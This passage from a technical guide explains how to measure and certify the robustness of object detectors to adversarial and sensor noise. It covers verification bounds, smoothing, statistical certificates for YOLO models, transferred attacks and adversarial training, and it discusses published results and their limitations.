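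Survival analysis can use all the objects at once. In an accelerated failure time model, the logarithm of the threshold depends on properties such as height in pixels, distance and class. If the coefficient for "less than 50 pixels high" is −0.69, small objects have about half the threshold of large ones of the same class, since e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.5. The model makes better use of data from small groups, but it assumes that size has the same proportional effect at every noise level, which may not be true.

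Evidence on these differences is patchy. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between classes in most of the networks they examined, but those networks classified handwritten digits. Pathak and colleagues tested detectors and showed that pixelation impairs detection of small objects most, although they did not measure a threshold for each object.

### Failures per second

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, measured failures against computing time instead of epsilon. They divided the number of misclassified images by the seconds of processing. They wanted a failure rate that they could compare with safety standards, which limit failures per hour, without testing millions of images. They attacked 100 images for each combination of attack and defence, using classifiers of handwritten digits and of small colour photographs.

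They report roughly 0.1 failures a second under attack for the digits and 100 for the photographs. The strictest safety level in their comparison allows fewer than 10⁻¹² failures a second in continuous operation. They conclude that every configuration they tested falls far short of safety-critical standards.

This comparison doesn't establish the conclusion, which may well be right. An attack that succeeds every time and takes half a second per image produces 2 failures a second. On a computer ten times as fast, it produces 20, although the classifier is no weaker. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware raises the figure. A standard for continuous operation limits failures per hour of use, and a car is not under constant successful attack while it is being driven. Meyers and colleagues argue that dust, flare and faulty sensors could produce the same errors by accident, which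 would make their figure an upper bound on the real rate. But they concede that their attacks may not be the fastest possible, so the bound isn't strict.

The paper tested only one limit on the size of the change, so its results can't show the level at which detections begin to fail. It gives that limit as one byte, which can't be converted to grey levels because a byte can hold any value from 0 to 255. Its confidence intervals cover different settings of the attacks and defences, not different samples of images.

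A follow-up, *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (2024), applied survival analysis to the time an attack needs to cause an error. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a thesis that includes the paper, lists perturbation size among the properties that could affect this time. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to run. A detector test can use the same survival models with epsilon in place of time, and record the attack's running time separately.

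## Proving a level at which detections still hold

Attacks limit an object's threshold only from above. To limit it from below, the tester needs a verifier, which considers all the allowed images together and tries to prove that the detector finds the object in every one. The threshold ε* therefore lies in a bracket:

highest certified level < ε* ≤ lowest level at which an attack succeeded.

A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an allowed image on which the detector fails), or no answer within the time or memory available. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how to narrow the bracket by repeatedly running a verifier at levels inside it. A proof raises the lower end to the level tested, and a counterexample lowers the upper end. The procedure stops when the bracket is narrow enough or time runs out. It resembles bisection with attacks,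 except that both ends are certain.

### Carrying ranges through the network

The simplest kind of verifier uses interval propagation, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2a − 3b from two pixel values, a = 100 and b = 50, so its output is 50. If each pixel may change by 1 grey level, the output lies between 2 × 99 − 3 × 51 = 45 and 2 × 101 − 3 × 49 = 55. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues to the end of the network. If no combination of values in the final ranges would count as a failure, the verifier has proved that the detection holds for every allowed image.

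The ranges are usually wider than necessary. Suppose a second unit computes 2a − 3b + 10, which lies between 55 and 65, and the next layer subtracts the first output from the second. The difference is always 10, but interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 20 because it treats the two outputs as independent. Such errors build up from layer to layer, until the ranges allow failures that no image can cause. The CROWN method gives narrower ranges by expressing the limits as formulas in the pixel values, so that terms such as 2a − 3b cancel, but it takes more time and memory.

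When a verifier of this kind finds no proof, the detector may still be robust at that level.

### From ranges to a guaranteed IoU

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied these methods to a network that locates the runway during an aircraft's landing approach. Their technique, later named VerifIoU, uses an existing verifier to find the range of positions each edge of the detected box can take. It then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges can have with the true box.

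Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and each edge of the detected box may lie up to 10 pixels inside or outside its true position. A naive calculation bounds each part of the IoU formula separately. The smallest possible overlap is 80 × 80 = 6,400 square pixels and the largest possible detected box is 120 × 120 = 14,400, so the union could apparently be as large as 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000. The guaranteed IoU would then be 6,400 / 18,000 = 0.36, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

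But no single box is both 80 and 120 pixels wide. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position, so the worst box must be one of the 16 with every edge at one end of its range. The worst is the 80 × 80 box, with an IoU of 6,400 / 10,000 = 0.64, so the detection passes.

They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. The table gives the percentage of runway boxes that they could certify at an IoU of 0.5. They do not state the pixel scale, so the grey levels assume a scale from 0 to 1:

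| Method for the network's ranges | Method for IoU | 0.10 grey levels | 0.15 grey levels | 0.20 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals combined with CROWN | Exact | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | Naive | 25.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| CROWN | Exact | 97.2 | 75.0 | 27.8 |

Every row uses the same network and images, yet the certified share at the lowest level ranges from 0 to 97.2 percent. A certified level therefore depends on the verifier as well as the detector, and a low one may mean only that the verifier is weak.

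These levels are also so low that saving the image as an 8-bit file would remove the noise, so the certificates matter only for noise inside the software. Cohen and colleagues certified larger changes in brightness, where every pixel changes by the same amount. On the same assumption about scale, they certified 94.4 percent of boxes for brightness changes of about 1 grey level and 66.7 percent at about 2. Only one quantity varies in a brightness change, so the verifier has far fewer images to cover. The guaranteed IoU was lower in images taken far from the runway, dropping as low as 0.34 with a change of about half a grey level.

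The network has only six layers and outputs only the four coordinates of one box, with no classes, confidence scores or NMS. A certificate for a detector may also be of little use if the next component is fragile. In the landing system that Cohen and colleagues consider, a second network locates the runway's corners inside the detected box. They could certify every box at a noise level of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but an earlier study of the second task had certified all its images only at 10⁻⁸, so the two stages together could be certified only at 10⁻⁸.

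### Using an existing verifier

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, made the IoU test part of the network itself. Most verifiers can't handle the division in the IoU formula, but an IoU above 0.5 is the same as

overlap − 0.5 × union > 0.

Elboher and colleagues added layers that compute the left-hand side, then used a standard verifier, Alpha-Beta-CROWN, to check whether any allowed image makes that value zero or negative. The verifier begins with an attack, since a successful one settles the question. If the attack fails, it computes quick bounds like those above, and if they are too loose, it uses branch and bound.

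Most networks contain many ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They are a common source of loose bounds, because the verifier can only approximate a ReLU's output when the range of its input includes both signs. Branch and bound splits the problem into a case where the input is positive and a case where it is negative, which makes the ReLU's output exact in each. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

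The number of cases can double with each split, so 30 undecided ReLUs could produce about a billion. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found a way to skip many intermediate cases, which cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 problems with small image classifiers. That saving is useful, but a few more undecided ReLUs would cancel it.

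Elboher and colleagues trained networks with two or three convolutional layers, followed by two or three simpler ones. The networks located digits in 90 × 90 images, traffic signs in 64 × 64 images and runways in 224 × 224 images, with one object in each. The table compares their results with the best interval method that they took from Cohen and colleagues' work, over a range of noise levels:

| Images | Method | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
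|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 |
| Digits | Interval method | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Runways | Elboher and colleagues | 135 | 259 | 286 |
| Runways | Interval method | 263 | 0 | 457 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that their method settles about 70 percent more cases, but the whole gain comes from counterexamples, which an ordinary attack might also have found. The interval method produced more proofs on both sets of images, so it was better at raising the lower end of the bracket. The comparison also left out CROWN alone, which had given Cohen and colleagues their best results, and the runway totals differ (680 cases against 720).

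A stricter failure criterion makes robustness harder to prove. For traffic signs at a noise level of 10⁻⁴, Elboher and colleagues certified all 100 images with an IoU limit of 0.5, 84 with a limit of 0.6, and 55 with a limit of 0.7.

Verification is hardest near the threshold. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search for the epsilon levels at which results change from proofs to counterexamples. The search used steps of 0.02, then 0.002 near the transition, where many runs reached the one-hour limit and timed out. Far below the threshold, rough bounds are enough for a proof, and far above it, an attack quickly finds a failure. In between, the verifier may have to check a huge number of cases, so a gap often remains between the highest epsilon with a proof and the lowest with a counterexample.

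### Why exact proofs don't reach full detectors

According to Liu and colleagues, even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO model with 640 × 640 images. Their server had 503 gigabytes. A rough calculation shows why so much is needed. A YOLO model with 25,200 candidate boxes and 85 numbers per box has about 2.1 million outputs. If the limit for each output is a formula with one coefficient for each of the 1,228,800 pixel values, the formulas have 2.6 trillion coefficients in total, which take about 10,000 gigabytes at four bytes each. Plain intervals avoid these formulas, but they proved nothing even for the six-layer runway network.

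Researchers therefore work on smaller versions of the problem. The annual competition for neural network verifiers has a YOLO benchmark, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes as a YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. The network takes 52 × 52 images, which have about 1/150 as many input values as 640 × 640 images, and outputs 845 candidate boxes. The verifier has to prove that at least one candidate always detects the same object with enough confidence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the reduced backbone. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which deals with changes of camera viewpoint, simplifies the task further by shrinking runway photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and checking only whether a runway is visible, not where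 it is.

Researchers have made some progress towards certifying real detectors. Lébé and colleagues describe work by Nirala and Sarkar, who trained and certified a runway detector based on YOLOv2 for maximum-change noise on 128 × 128 crops. They also used interval propagation during training, so that the network learns to keep its ranges narrow. Verifiers can now handle versions of SSD and YOLOv3 too, when each image contains a single object. But Lébé and colleagues judge that formal methods do not yet apply to large detectors and data sets. Someone testing a car's detector on a crowded street can't currently expect a proof against every allowed change.

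### Certifying a smoothed detector

Another approach is to change the detector into one that is easier to certify. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing, which works with any detector and needs no retraining. The smoothed detector adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs the original detector on all of them, and reports the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge.

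An attacker who changes the original image shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the random noise, the new copies are statistically similar to the old ones, so the median can't move far. For normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and a Euclidean budget of ε, the attacked median must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

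Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the left edge has a median position of 200 pixels and those percentiles are 196 and 205, no perturbation within the budget can move the smoothed edge outside 196 to 205. The tester does the same for the other edges and for the confidence score, then calculates the lowest IoU. The percentiles come from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, but it does cover an attacker.

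Because the guarantee uses the Euclidean norm, it is of little use against faint noise spread across a whole image. If σ is 10 grey levels, a budget of ε = σ lets an attacker change one pixel value by 10, or 100 values by 1 each. Changing all 1,228,800 values of a YOLO input by 1 grey level gives a Euclidean norm of 1,109, which is 111 times σ. Certifying detections at that norm would require a percentile far too extreme to estimate. Even at ε = 6σ, the required percentile is about one in a billion, and Liu and colleagues estimate that smoothing would take 3.9 billion samples in a case with that ratio.

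The certificate also applies only to the smoothed detector, so a team that certifies it and then installs the original has no guarantee. The smoothed detector is slow. Lébé and colleagues note that Chiang and colleagues ran the original 2,000 times for each detection, which takes a minute per image at 0.03 seconds per run. That delay might be acceptable for the hospital with archived scans, but not for a car that processes 20 images a second.

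Smoothing can also certify detectors against changes measured in physical units, such as angle and distance. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certified detectors that combine a camera with lidar against the vehicle ahead turning or moving further away. In the CARLA simulator, their best results for turning were 100 percent for detecting the vehicle and 53 percent for placing its box accurately enough. The proof assumes that the image changes regularly between closely spaced angles, an assumption that Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove.

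### A statistical guarantee for full YOLO models

Liu and colleagues certify the original detector, including NMS, at full size. In exchange, they give up the claim that it withstands every allowed change. Their certificate, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, covers one object in one image. It means that the detector finds the object under at least 98 percent of random perturbations within the budget, with 98 percent confidence. The method has three steps:

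1. **Find the range of outputs.** Run the detector on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and record the furthest that each output number moves from its original value. Then run it on 5,000 new copies and find the one factor by which all these ranges must grow to contain every new output.
2. **Check NMS over the whole range.** Look for a candidate box that has the right class, a confidence of at least 0.25 and enough IoU with the object, whatever values the outputs take within their ranges. No badly placed box of the same class may be able to outscore it and delete it. If such a candidate exists, NMS always leaves a correct box.
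3. **Remove impossible outputs.** If the check fails, it produces a set of output values that would lose the object. The ranges include combinations that the detector never produces, so use 2,000 more runs to estimate how far these values are from real outputs. If they are far away, exclude the region around them and repeat the second step.

The first step needs few samples because it estimates only one factor, and the guarantee requires more samples as the number of estimated quantities grows. A standard sampling method that sets a separate limit for each of the 25,200 candidates would need about 11.6 million samples. With one factor, the formula that Liu and colleagues use requires only about 2,000 new copies for 99 percent coverage at 99 percent confidence, so 5,000 is ample. One round of the third step lowers both coverage and confidence by one percentage point, to 98 percent. The total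 is 37,000 runs.

They tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 COCO photographs containing 527 objects. The noise was uniform, with a maximum of 1 or 2 grey levels. To check the certificates, they ran a million further random perturbations for each object. The certified counts in this table follow from the percentages they report, for an IoU limit of 0.5:

| Detector | Noise (grey levels) | Objects that held up in the million-draw check | Certified objects | Certified objects that did not hold up |
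|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 374 | 360 | 2 |
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 365 | 313 | 0 |
| YOLOv5x | 1 | 387 | 368 | 1 |
| YOLOv5x | 2 | 372 | 338 | 1 |
| YOLOv8x | 1 | 385 | 366 | 0 |
| YOLOv8x | 2 | 370 | 333 | 1 |
| YOLO11x | 1 | 390 | 374 | 4 |
| YOLO11x | 2 | 379 | 325 | 2 |

Across all eight models, 98.6 to 100 percent of the certified detections held. The method also certified 85 to 97 percent of the detections that did hold, depending on the model and level. About a quarter of the objects had no detection that held even at 1 grey level. Doubling the noise raised that share only slightly, so the detectors probably missed most of these objects in the clean photographs.

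The certificates also held on 40 images from Liu and colleagues' own test vehicles, though the noise was less than 1 grey level. Changing only the method's second step let them certify that noise creates no false detections, but they tested that version on just ten photographs.

Direct random sampling is a much simpler test that can support the same formal claim. By the same calculation as for the hospital's tumours, 194 independent random draws without a miss are enough to claim a success rate of at least 98 percent with 98 percent confidence. With 37,000 draws and no failures, the tester could claim a failure rate below about 0.011 percent. Liu and colleagues' method has the advantage of checking combinations of outputs that no draw produced, which may catch rare failures. The million-draw results suggest that its certificates are more reliable than the stated 98 percent. But direct sampling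 is a better starting point for a team that needs only a failure rate for random noise, because it is easier to explain and check.

The noise levels are also low for a camera. Uniform noise of up to 2 grey levels has a standard deviation of 2/√3, or about 1.2, compared with 2 in daylight and 6 at night for the car camera in the earlier example. Liu and colleagues avoided higher levels because failures became so easy to find that the methods they were comparing would have looked alike. A team could instead use the camera's own noise distribution, since the guarantee holds for any distribution the team can draw independent samples from.

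### Why the guarantee does not cover an attacker

Liu and colleagues compared the lowest IoU they could guarantee for each object with the lowest IoU that a 20-step PGD attack produced. With an IoU limit of 0.5, the average difference was between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the model and noise level, which is very large for a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Two effects contribute to the average difference between the guaranteed IoU and the IoU after the attack. The method's ranges are wider than the real ones, so it sometimes guarantees nothing for an object that the attack can't hide. If the attack leaves an IoU of 0.7 and the guarantee is 0, the difference is 0.7. In other cases, the guarantee is too high. If a certificate guarantees an IoU of 0.8 under random noise and the attack removes the box entirely, the difference is 0.8. The average uses absolute differences, so it doesn't distinguish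 between the two cases.

Most of the gap probably comes from the second effect, the damage that computed noise does and random noise does not. Liu and colleagues tried the standard sampling method with a million draws, which has no widened ranges and estimates the lowest IoU directly from random noise. Its average difference from the attack was even larger, at 0.47 to 0.62. Even a perfect bound for random noise would be far from the result of an attack, although Liu and colleagues treat a smaller difference as a sign of a more accurate bound. The size of the gap is uncertain, because their separate test of different NMS settings gave differences of only 0.07 to 0.16.

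A guarantee for 98 percent of perturbations does not rule out an attack. If each value in a 640 × 640 image can stay the same or change by 1 grey level in either direction, there are about 10 to the power of 586,000 allowed images. Two percent of them is still a huge number, and an attacker needs only one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as robustness to realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, not to attacks.

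For sensor noise, a failure rate of 2 percent may be acceptable if the tracker fills in short gaps between detections. But the certificate covers only one frame, so it does not apply to the next one, which shows the pedestrian at a different size and angle.

### A bracket for one pedestrian

Suppose a team has a detector small enough for a verifier and wants the threshold of one pedestrian, for noise inside the software. With invented results, the search could go as follows:

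| Run | Level (grey levels) | Result | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | Hides the pedestrian | 0 to 4 |
| Attack | 2 | Fails | 0 to 4 |
| Attack | 3 | Hides the pedestrian | 0 to 3 |
| Verifier | 0.5 | Proof | 0.5 to 3 |
| Verifier | 1.5 | No answer after an hour | 0.5 to 3 |
| Verifier | 1 | Proof | 1 to 3 |
| Verifier | 2 | Counterexample | 1 to 2 |
| Verifier | 1.25 | No answer after an hour | 1 to 2 |

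The threshold is above 1 and at most 2. Bisection with attacks alone would have put it between 2 and 3, because the attack at 2 missed an image that the verifier later found. The team should add that image to its attack results and investigate why the attack missed it.

For this pedestrian, the detector provably meets a requirement of 1 grey level but fails a requirement of 2. Whether it meets 1.5 is unknown. Noise in a stored 8-bit file can change pixel values only by whole levels, so the team would round the counterexample's pixel values, save the file and run the detector on it again. If the detector still misses the pedestrian, the threshold for stored files is exactly 2.

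A certificate from Liu and colleagues' method at 2 grey levels would be consistent with the counterexample, because the detector could find the pedestrian under 98 percent of random perturbations and still miss them in the image the verifier found. Such a certificate therefore can't raise the lower end of the bracket, and neither can one for a smoothed version of the detector.

The same reasoning bounds the failure rate of a whole test set. Suppose a test set has 200 objects and, at 1 grey level, attacks hide 6, the verifier proves 130 safe, and 64 remain undecided. The worst-case failure rate in the sample is then between 3 and 35 percent. To show that the sample meets a 5 percent limit, the team would need proofs for at least 190 objects. To apply that result beyond the sample, it would also have to allow for sampling error.

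## Comparing detectors and retesting after a change

A team choosing between two detectors usually compares their degradation curves under attack. The comparison is fair only if the team tests both detectors on the same images and at the same noise levels, using equally strong attacks computed separately against each detector.

### Reading two curves together

Lébé and colleagues compared an ordinary SSD with two versions designed to react less to small input changes. The designs limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, both measured by the Euclidean norm. For example, a layer that computes 3a + 4b has a constant of 5, because moving the input (a, b) a distance of 1 in the worst direction changes the result by √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing both weights by 5 gives 0.6a + 0.8b, which has a constant of 1. If every layer in a chain has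 a constant of at most 1, so does the whole chain.

Training under the limit makes a detector more robust because the network can't separate a pedestrian from the background by amplifying tiny differences between pixels, so it has to rely on larger ones. Dividing the weights alone doesn't help, because it shrinks the differences between class scores by the same factor as the effect of the noise.

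LipSSD, the stricter version, limits the Lipschitz constant of the layers that produce the class scores, except for one pooling layer with a constant of 3. It does not limit the final layers that calculate the box positions, and Lébé and colleagues offer no certified bound for the detector. SLipSSD, the looser version, rescales its layers' outputs, which raises the constant and improves accuracy on clean images. Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, but running it takes no longer.

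On KITTI, a set of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, LipSSD kept an mAP of 70.4 at a Euclidean budget of 1 and 48.9 at a budget of 3 under an attack on the box loss. The ordinary SSD kept 27.5 and 7.0. The images measured 1024 × 1024 pixels, so these budgets allow average changes of only about 0.14 and 0.43 grey levels. Under TOG's vanishing attack, the mAP was:

| Detector | Clean | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
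|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 43.2 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 64.9 |

SLipSSD leads LipSSD on clean images and at a budget of 1, but trails it by almost 22 points at 3, so their curves cross between those budgets. A team that tested at only one of the two budgets would choose a different detector depending on which it used. An early sign of the reversal is that SLipSSD has already lost 3.7 points by a budget of 1, while LipSSD has lost only 0.9. The team should compare the detectors at the budget in its requirement and at the next budget up, where a narrow lead may disappear.

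A small difference between two detectors may also be due to chance. Testing both on the same objects makes this easier to judge, because the team can ignore the objects on which the detectors agree. Suppose that, out of 300 objects in separate images, detector A loses 12 and detector B loses 22, including 10 that both lose. A alone then loses 2 objects and B alone loses 12, so they disagree on 14. If the two were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3 percent of the time. Treating the totals of 12 and 22 as results from unrelated samples would give about 8 percent, which is much weaker evidence of a difference.

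### The cost in clean accuracy

Making a detector more robust to noise usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. On Pascal VOC photographs, the ordinary SSD had a clean mAP of 78.7, compared with 65.1 for SLipSSD and 56.6 for LipSSD. Under the box-loss attack at a budget of 3, the order reversed, with mAPs of 2.6, 16.4 and 33.2 respectively. Lébé and colleagues can adjust this trade-off with a training setting called the temperature, where lower values make the detector more robust but reduce its clean mAP.

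LipSSD gives up some accuracy for robustness, and how much depends heavily on the images. It lost 22.1 points on Pascal VOC, 3.0 on KITTI and only 0.3 on LARD, a set of runway images. A small loss doesn't make the detector robust enough to use, however. On LARD, the box-loss attack at a budget of 1 left LipSSD with an mAP of 20.3, which is far better than the ordinary SSD's 1.6 but still too low for an aircraft to rely on.

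Training a model to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on clean images, but developers often don't report the clean accuracy of an undefended model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers were less accurate on clean images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the data set and the type of noise. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. In the almost half of comparisons where the designs matched exactly, the average gaps were 4.0 to 14.0 points. Bunzel recommends reporting an undefended model's clean accuracy with every robustness result, and the same rule makes sense for detectors.

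Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often the noise occurs, because the detector pays it on every image. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians in clean images and 60 percent under attack, while a robust one misses 6 percent and 20 percent. If a share q of encounters involves an attack, the robust detector misses fewer pedestrians overall only when

40q > 4(1 − q),

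that is, when more than about 9 percent of encounters involve an attack. Few cars would face attacks that often. The robust detector could still be the better choice if attacks cause much more harm than ordinary misses, for example because an attacker can make the detector miss the same pedestrian in every frame.

### Why transferred attacks can't rank detectors

In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, seven detectors trained on COCO faced the same four attacks on the Pascal VOC 2007 test photographs. The image-specific attacks used only YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and a version of Mask R-CNN to compute noise. FCOS, DETR, YOLOX and DINO, a more recent transformer-based detector, faced only noise that the attacks had computed against other models. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost under OSFD, the attack that transferred best:

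| Detector under test | Noise from YOLOv3 | Noise from Faster R-CNN | Noise from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.3 (direct) | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.7 | 95.7 (direct) | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 (direct) |
| FCOS | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| YOLOX | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Noise from YOLOv3 reduced mAP by more than 84 percent for every other detector in the table, but by only 27.3 percent for DINO. Across the three sources, DINO lost between 15.4 and 40.2 percent, and the other three attacks each reduced its mAP by less than 5 percent. Winter and colleagues describe DINO as robust to attacks transferred from other models, but acknowledge that the lack of a direct attack may partly explain the newer detectors' strong results.

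Direct attacks lower DINO's mAP far more than transferred ones. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked a DINO detector with the same type of backbone, using ten steps and a maximum change of 8 grey levels. Its mAP on COCO fell from 56.8 to 1.44. Yahn's earlier direct attack, AFOG, had left 7.3 at the same budget. Five transferred attacks with about twice the budget left between 42.3 and 50.7, and random noise at 8 grey levels left 56.2. A team with only the transferred results would have concluded that DINO loses at most about a quarter of its mAP at 16 grey levels, even though a direct attack at 8 removes nearly all of it.

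The damage from transferred noise depends partly on how similar the source model is to the target. In Winter and colleagues' test, the noise that harmed DINO most was computed against Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller version of DINO's. Jayasundara and colleagues computed noise against DETR, which DINO is based on, and applied it to a smaller DINO model, whose mAP fell from 49.2 to 12.2. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that noise transfers among variants of DETR but has limited effect on other types of network.

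The ranking under transferred noise can be the reverse of the ranking under direct attack. Nguyen and colleagues attacked seven detectors with EBAD and found no correlation between the two kinds of robustness. A version of YOLOv3 with a small backbone lost the most mAP under direct attack, 43.38 percent, and the least on average under noise computed against the other detectors, 4.41 percent. A team can use transferred attacks to estimate what an outsider with particular source models could do, but it should rank detectors by their results under noise computed against each one.

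### Adversarial training

The most common way to make a detector more robust is adversarial training, in which developers add computed noise to the training images and keep the correct boxes and labels. In each round of standard adversarial training, an attack finds noise that raises the current network's loss, and the developers then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the noisy images. The network changes in every round, so the attack has to compute new noise each time.

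Zhang and Wang adapted this method to detectors in 2019. For each training image, they computed one perturbation from the class loss and another from the box loss, each with a budget of 8 grey levels, and trained on whichever raised the total loss more. For an SSD tested at 8 grey levels, this training raised mAP from 1.5 to 29.1 under a class-loss attack and from 0.0 to 31.9 under a box-loss attack. It lowered mAP on clean images from 72.1 to 48.0.

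Another set of curves covered budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 grey levels. The ordinary SSD's score had already fallen from about 72 to about 4 at a budget of 2, while detectors trained on noisy images declined more gradually. The curves showed clearly that the training helped, but not where the ordinary detector began to fail, because almost all of its decline happened below the lowest budget tested.

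The gains depend on the attack and the noise level used in training. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on several sets of altered photographs and measured its mAP under different attacks:

| Images used for retraining | Clean | EBAD at 10 | EBAD at 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD at 10 grey levels | 75.4 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| EBAD at 50 grey levels | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
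| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training with EBAD at 10 grey levels barely lowered mAP on clean images but gave limited protection against EBAD at 50. Training at 50 protected better against both levels of EBAD and against OSFD, but lowered clean mAP by about 7 points. Training with a mixture of two attacks with different objectives gave the best overall result. Faster R-CNN benefited less from adversarial training. After training with EBAD at 50, its mAP was only 33.7 under OSFD noise computed with Faster R-CNN.

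These figures probably overstate the robustness of the retrained detectors. Several scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones (70.0 against 68.7 in the third row, for example). An effective direct attack should not improve a detector's score, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Winter and colleagues write that they tested the retrained detectors against the same set of attacks as before, but they do not mention computing new noise for the new parameters. If they reused the old noise, the results show how well the retrained detectors handle noise made for a different network.

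The first row of the table also supports this. Before any retraining, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 22.0 under EBAD at 10. Retraining on clean images alone raised that to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to training photographs that resemble the test photographs. Another possible reason is that the noise no longer fitted the changed parameters. A detector retrained on noisy images therefore needs to be compared with one retrained for the same time on clean images, or the team may credit the noise with gains that any retraining would have produced.

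Testing only with the attacks used in training can also put the wrong detector first. Lébé and colleagues applied Zhang and Wang's training method to an ordinary SSD and to SLipSSD, then attacked both on Pascal VOC at a Euclidean budget of 5, which allows an average change of about 2.5 grey levels:

| Attack | Used in training? | SSD | SLipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 64.1 | 61.2 |
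| Class loss | Yes | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Box loss | Yes | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | No | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG, invented objects | No | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG, vanished objects | No | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| TOG, mislabelled objects | No | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The ordinary SSD did better against the two attacks used in training, but SLipSSD did better against the other four, by up to 15 points. A real attacker has no reason to choose the attack that the developers trained on. *AdROD* describes the same weakness in defences against printed patches, where detectors trained on one kind of patch may fail against another.

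### What an update can break

A new version of a detector can be more robust on average and still miss objects under noise that the old one detected. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in seven image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The test used 2,000 small photographs, with noise limited to 8 grey levels and computed separately for each classifier. When a more robust classifier replaced a less robust one, roughly 2 to 6 percent of the photographs went from being classified correctly under attack to being misclassified.

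In one such replacement, the overall failure rate under attack fell from 41.55 to 40.65 percent. But 6.3 percent of the photographs went from withstanding the attack to failing, so about 7.2 percent must have gone the other way. The result therefore changed for about 13.5 percent of the photographs, while the overall rate changed by less than one point.

Improving clean accuracy can do far more damage to robustness. Angioni and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the robust classifiers on clean images, using a method designed to avoid new mistakes on them. Its clean error rate fell from 12.89 to 5.35 percent, so a team that checked only clean accuracy would have approved the update, but its error rate under attack rose from 40.65 to 84.05 percent.

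Angioni and colleagues propose a training method that penalizes a new model for failing on images the old model withstood. It reduced the rate of such failures in seven of ten replacements, by less than one percentage point each time, and increased it in the other three, so this kind of training can't replace a comparison of individual results. They did not test detectors, whose results can change in more ways because each image can contain many objects.

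### What to rerun after each kind of change

Some old results remain valid after a change, which can save computing time:

| Change | Results that remain valid | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | None | Everything |
| Higher confidence threshold | Objects recorded as lost | Clean images; attacks on objects that survived |
| Lower confidence threshold | Objects recorded as surviving | Clean images; attacks on objects that were lost or newly found; false detections |
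| New camera | None for images from the new camera | Everything, after measuring the new camera's noise |

Weights are the parameters that training adjusts, so even a short round of extra training counts as new weights. Converting a detector to lower-precision numbers to run it on a smaller chip also counts, because the conversion changes the calculation that the attack exploits.

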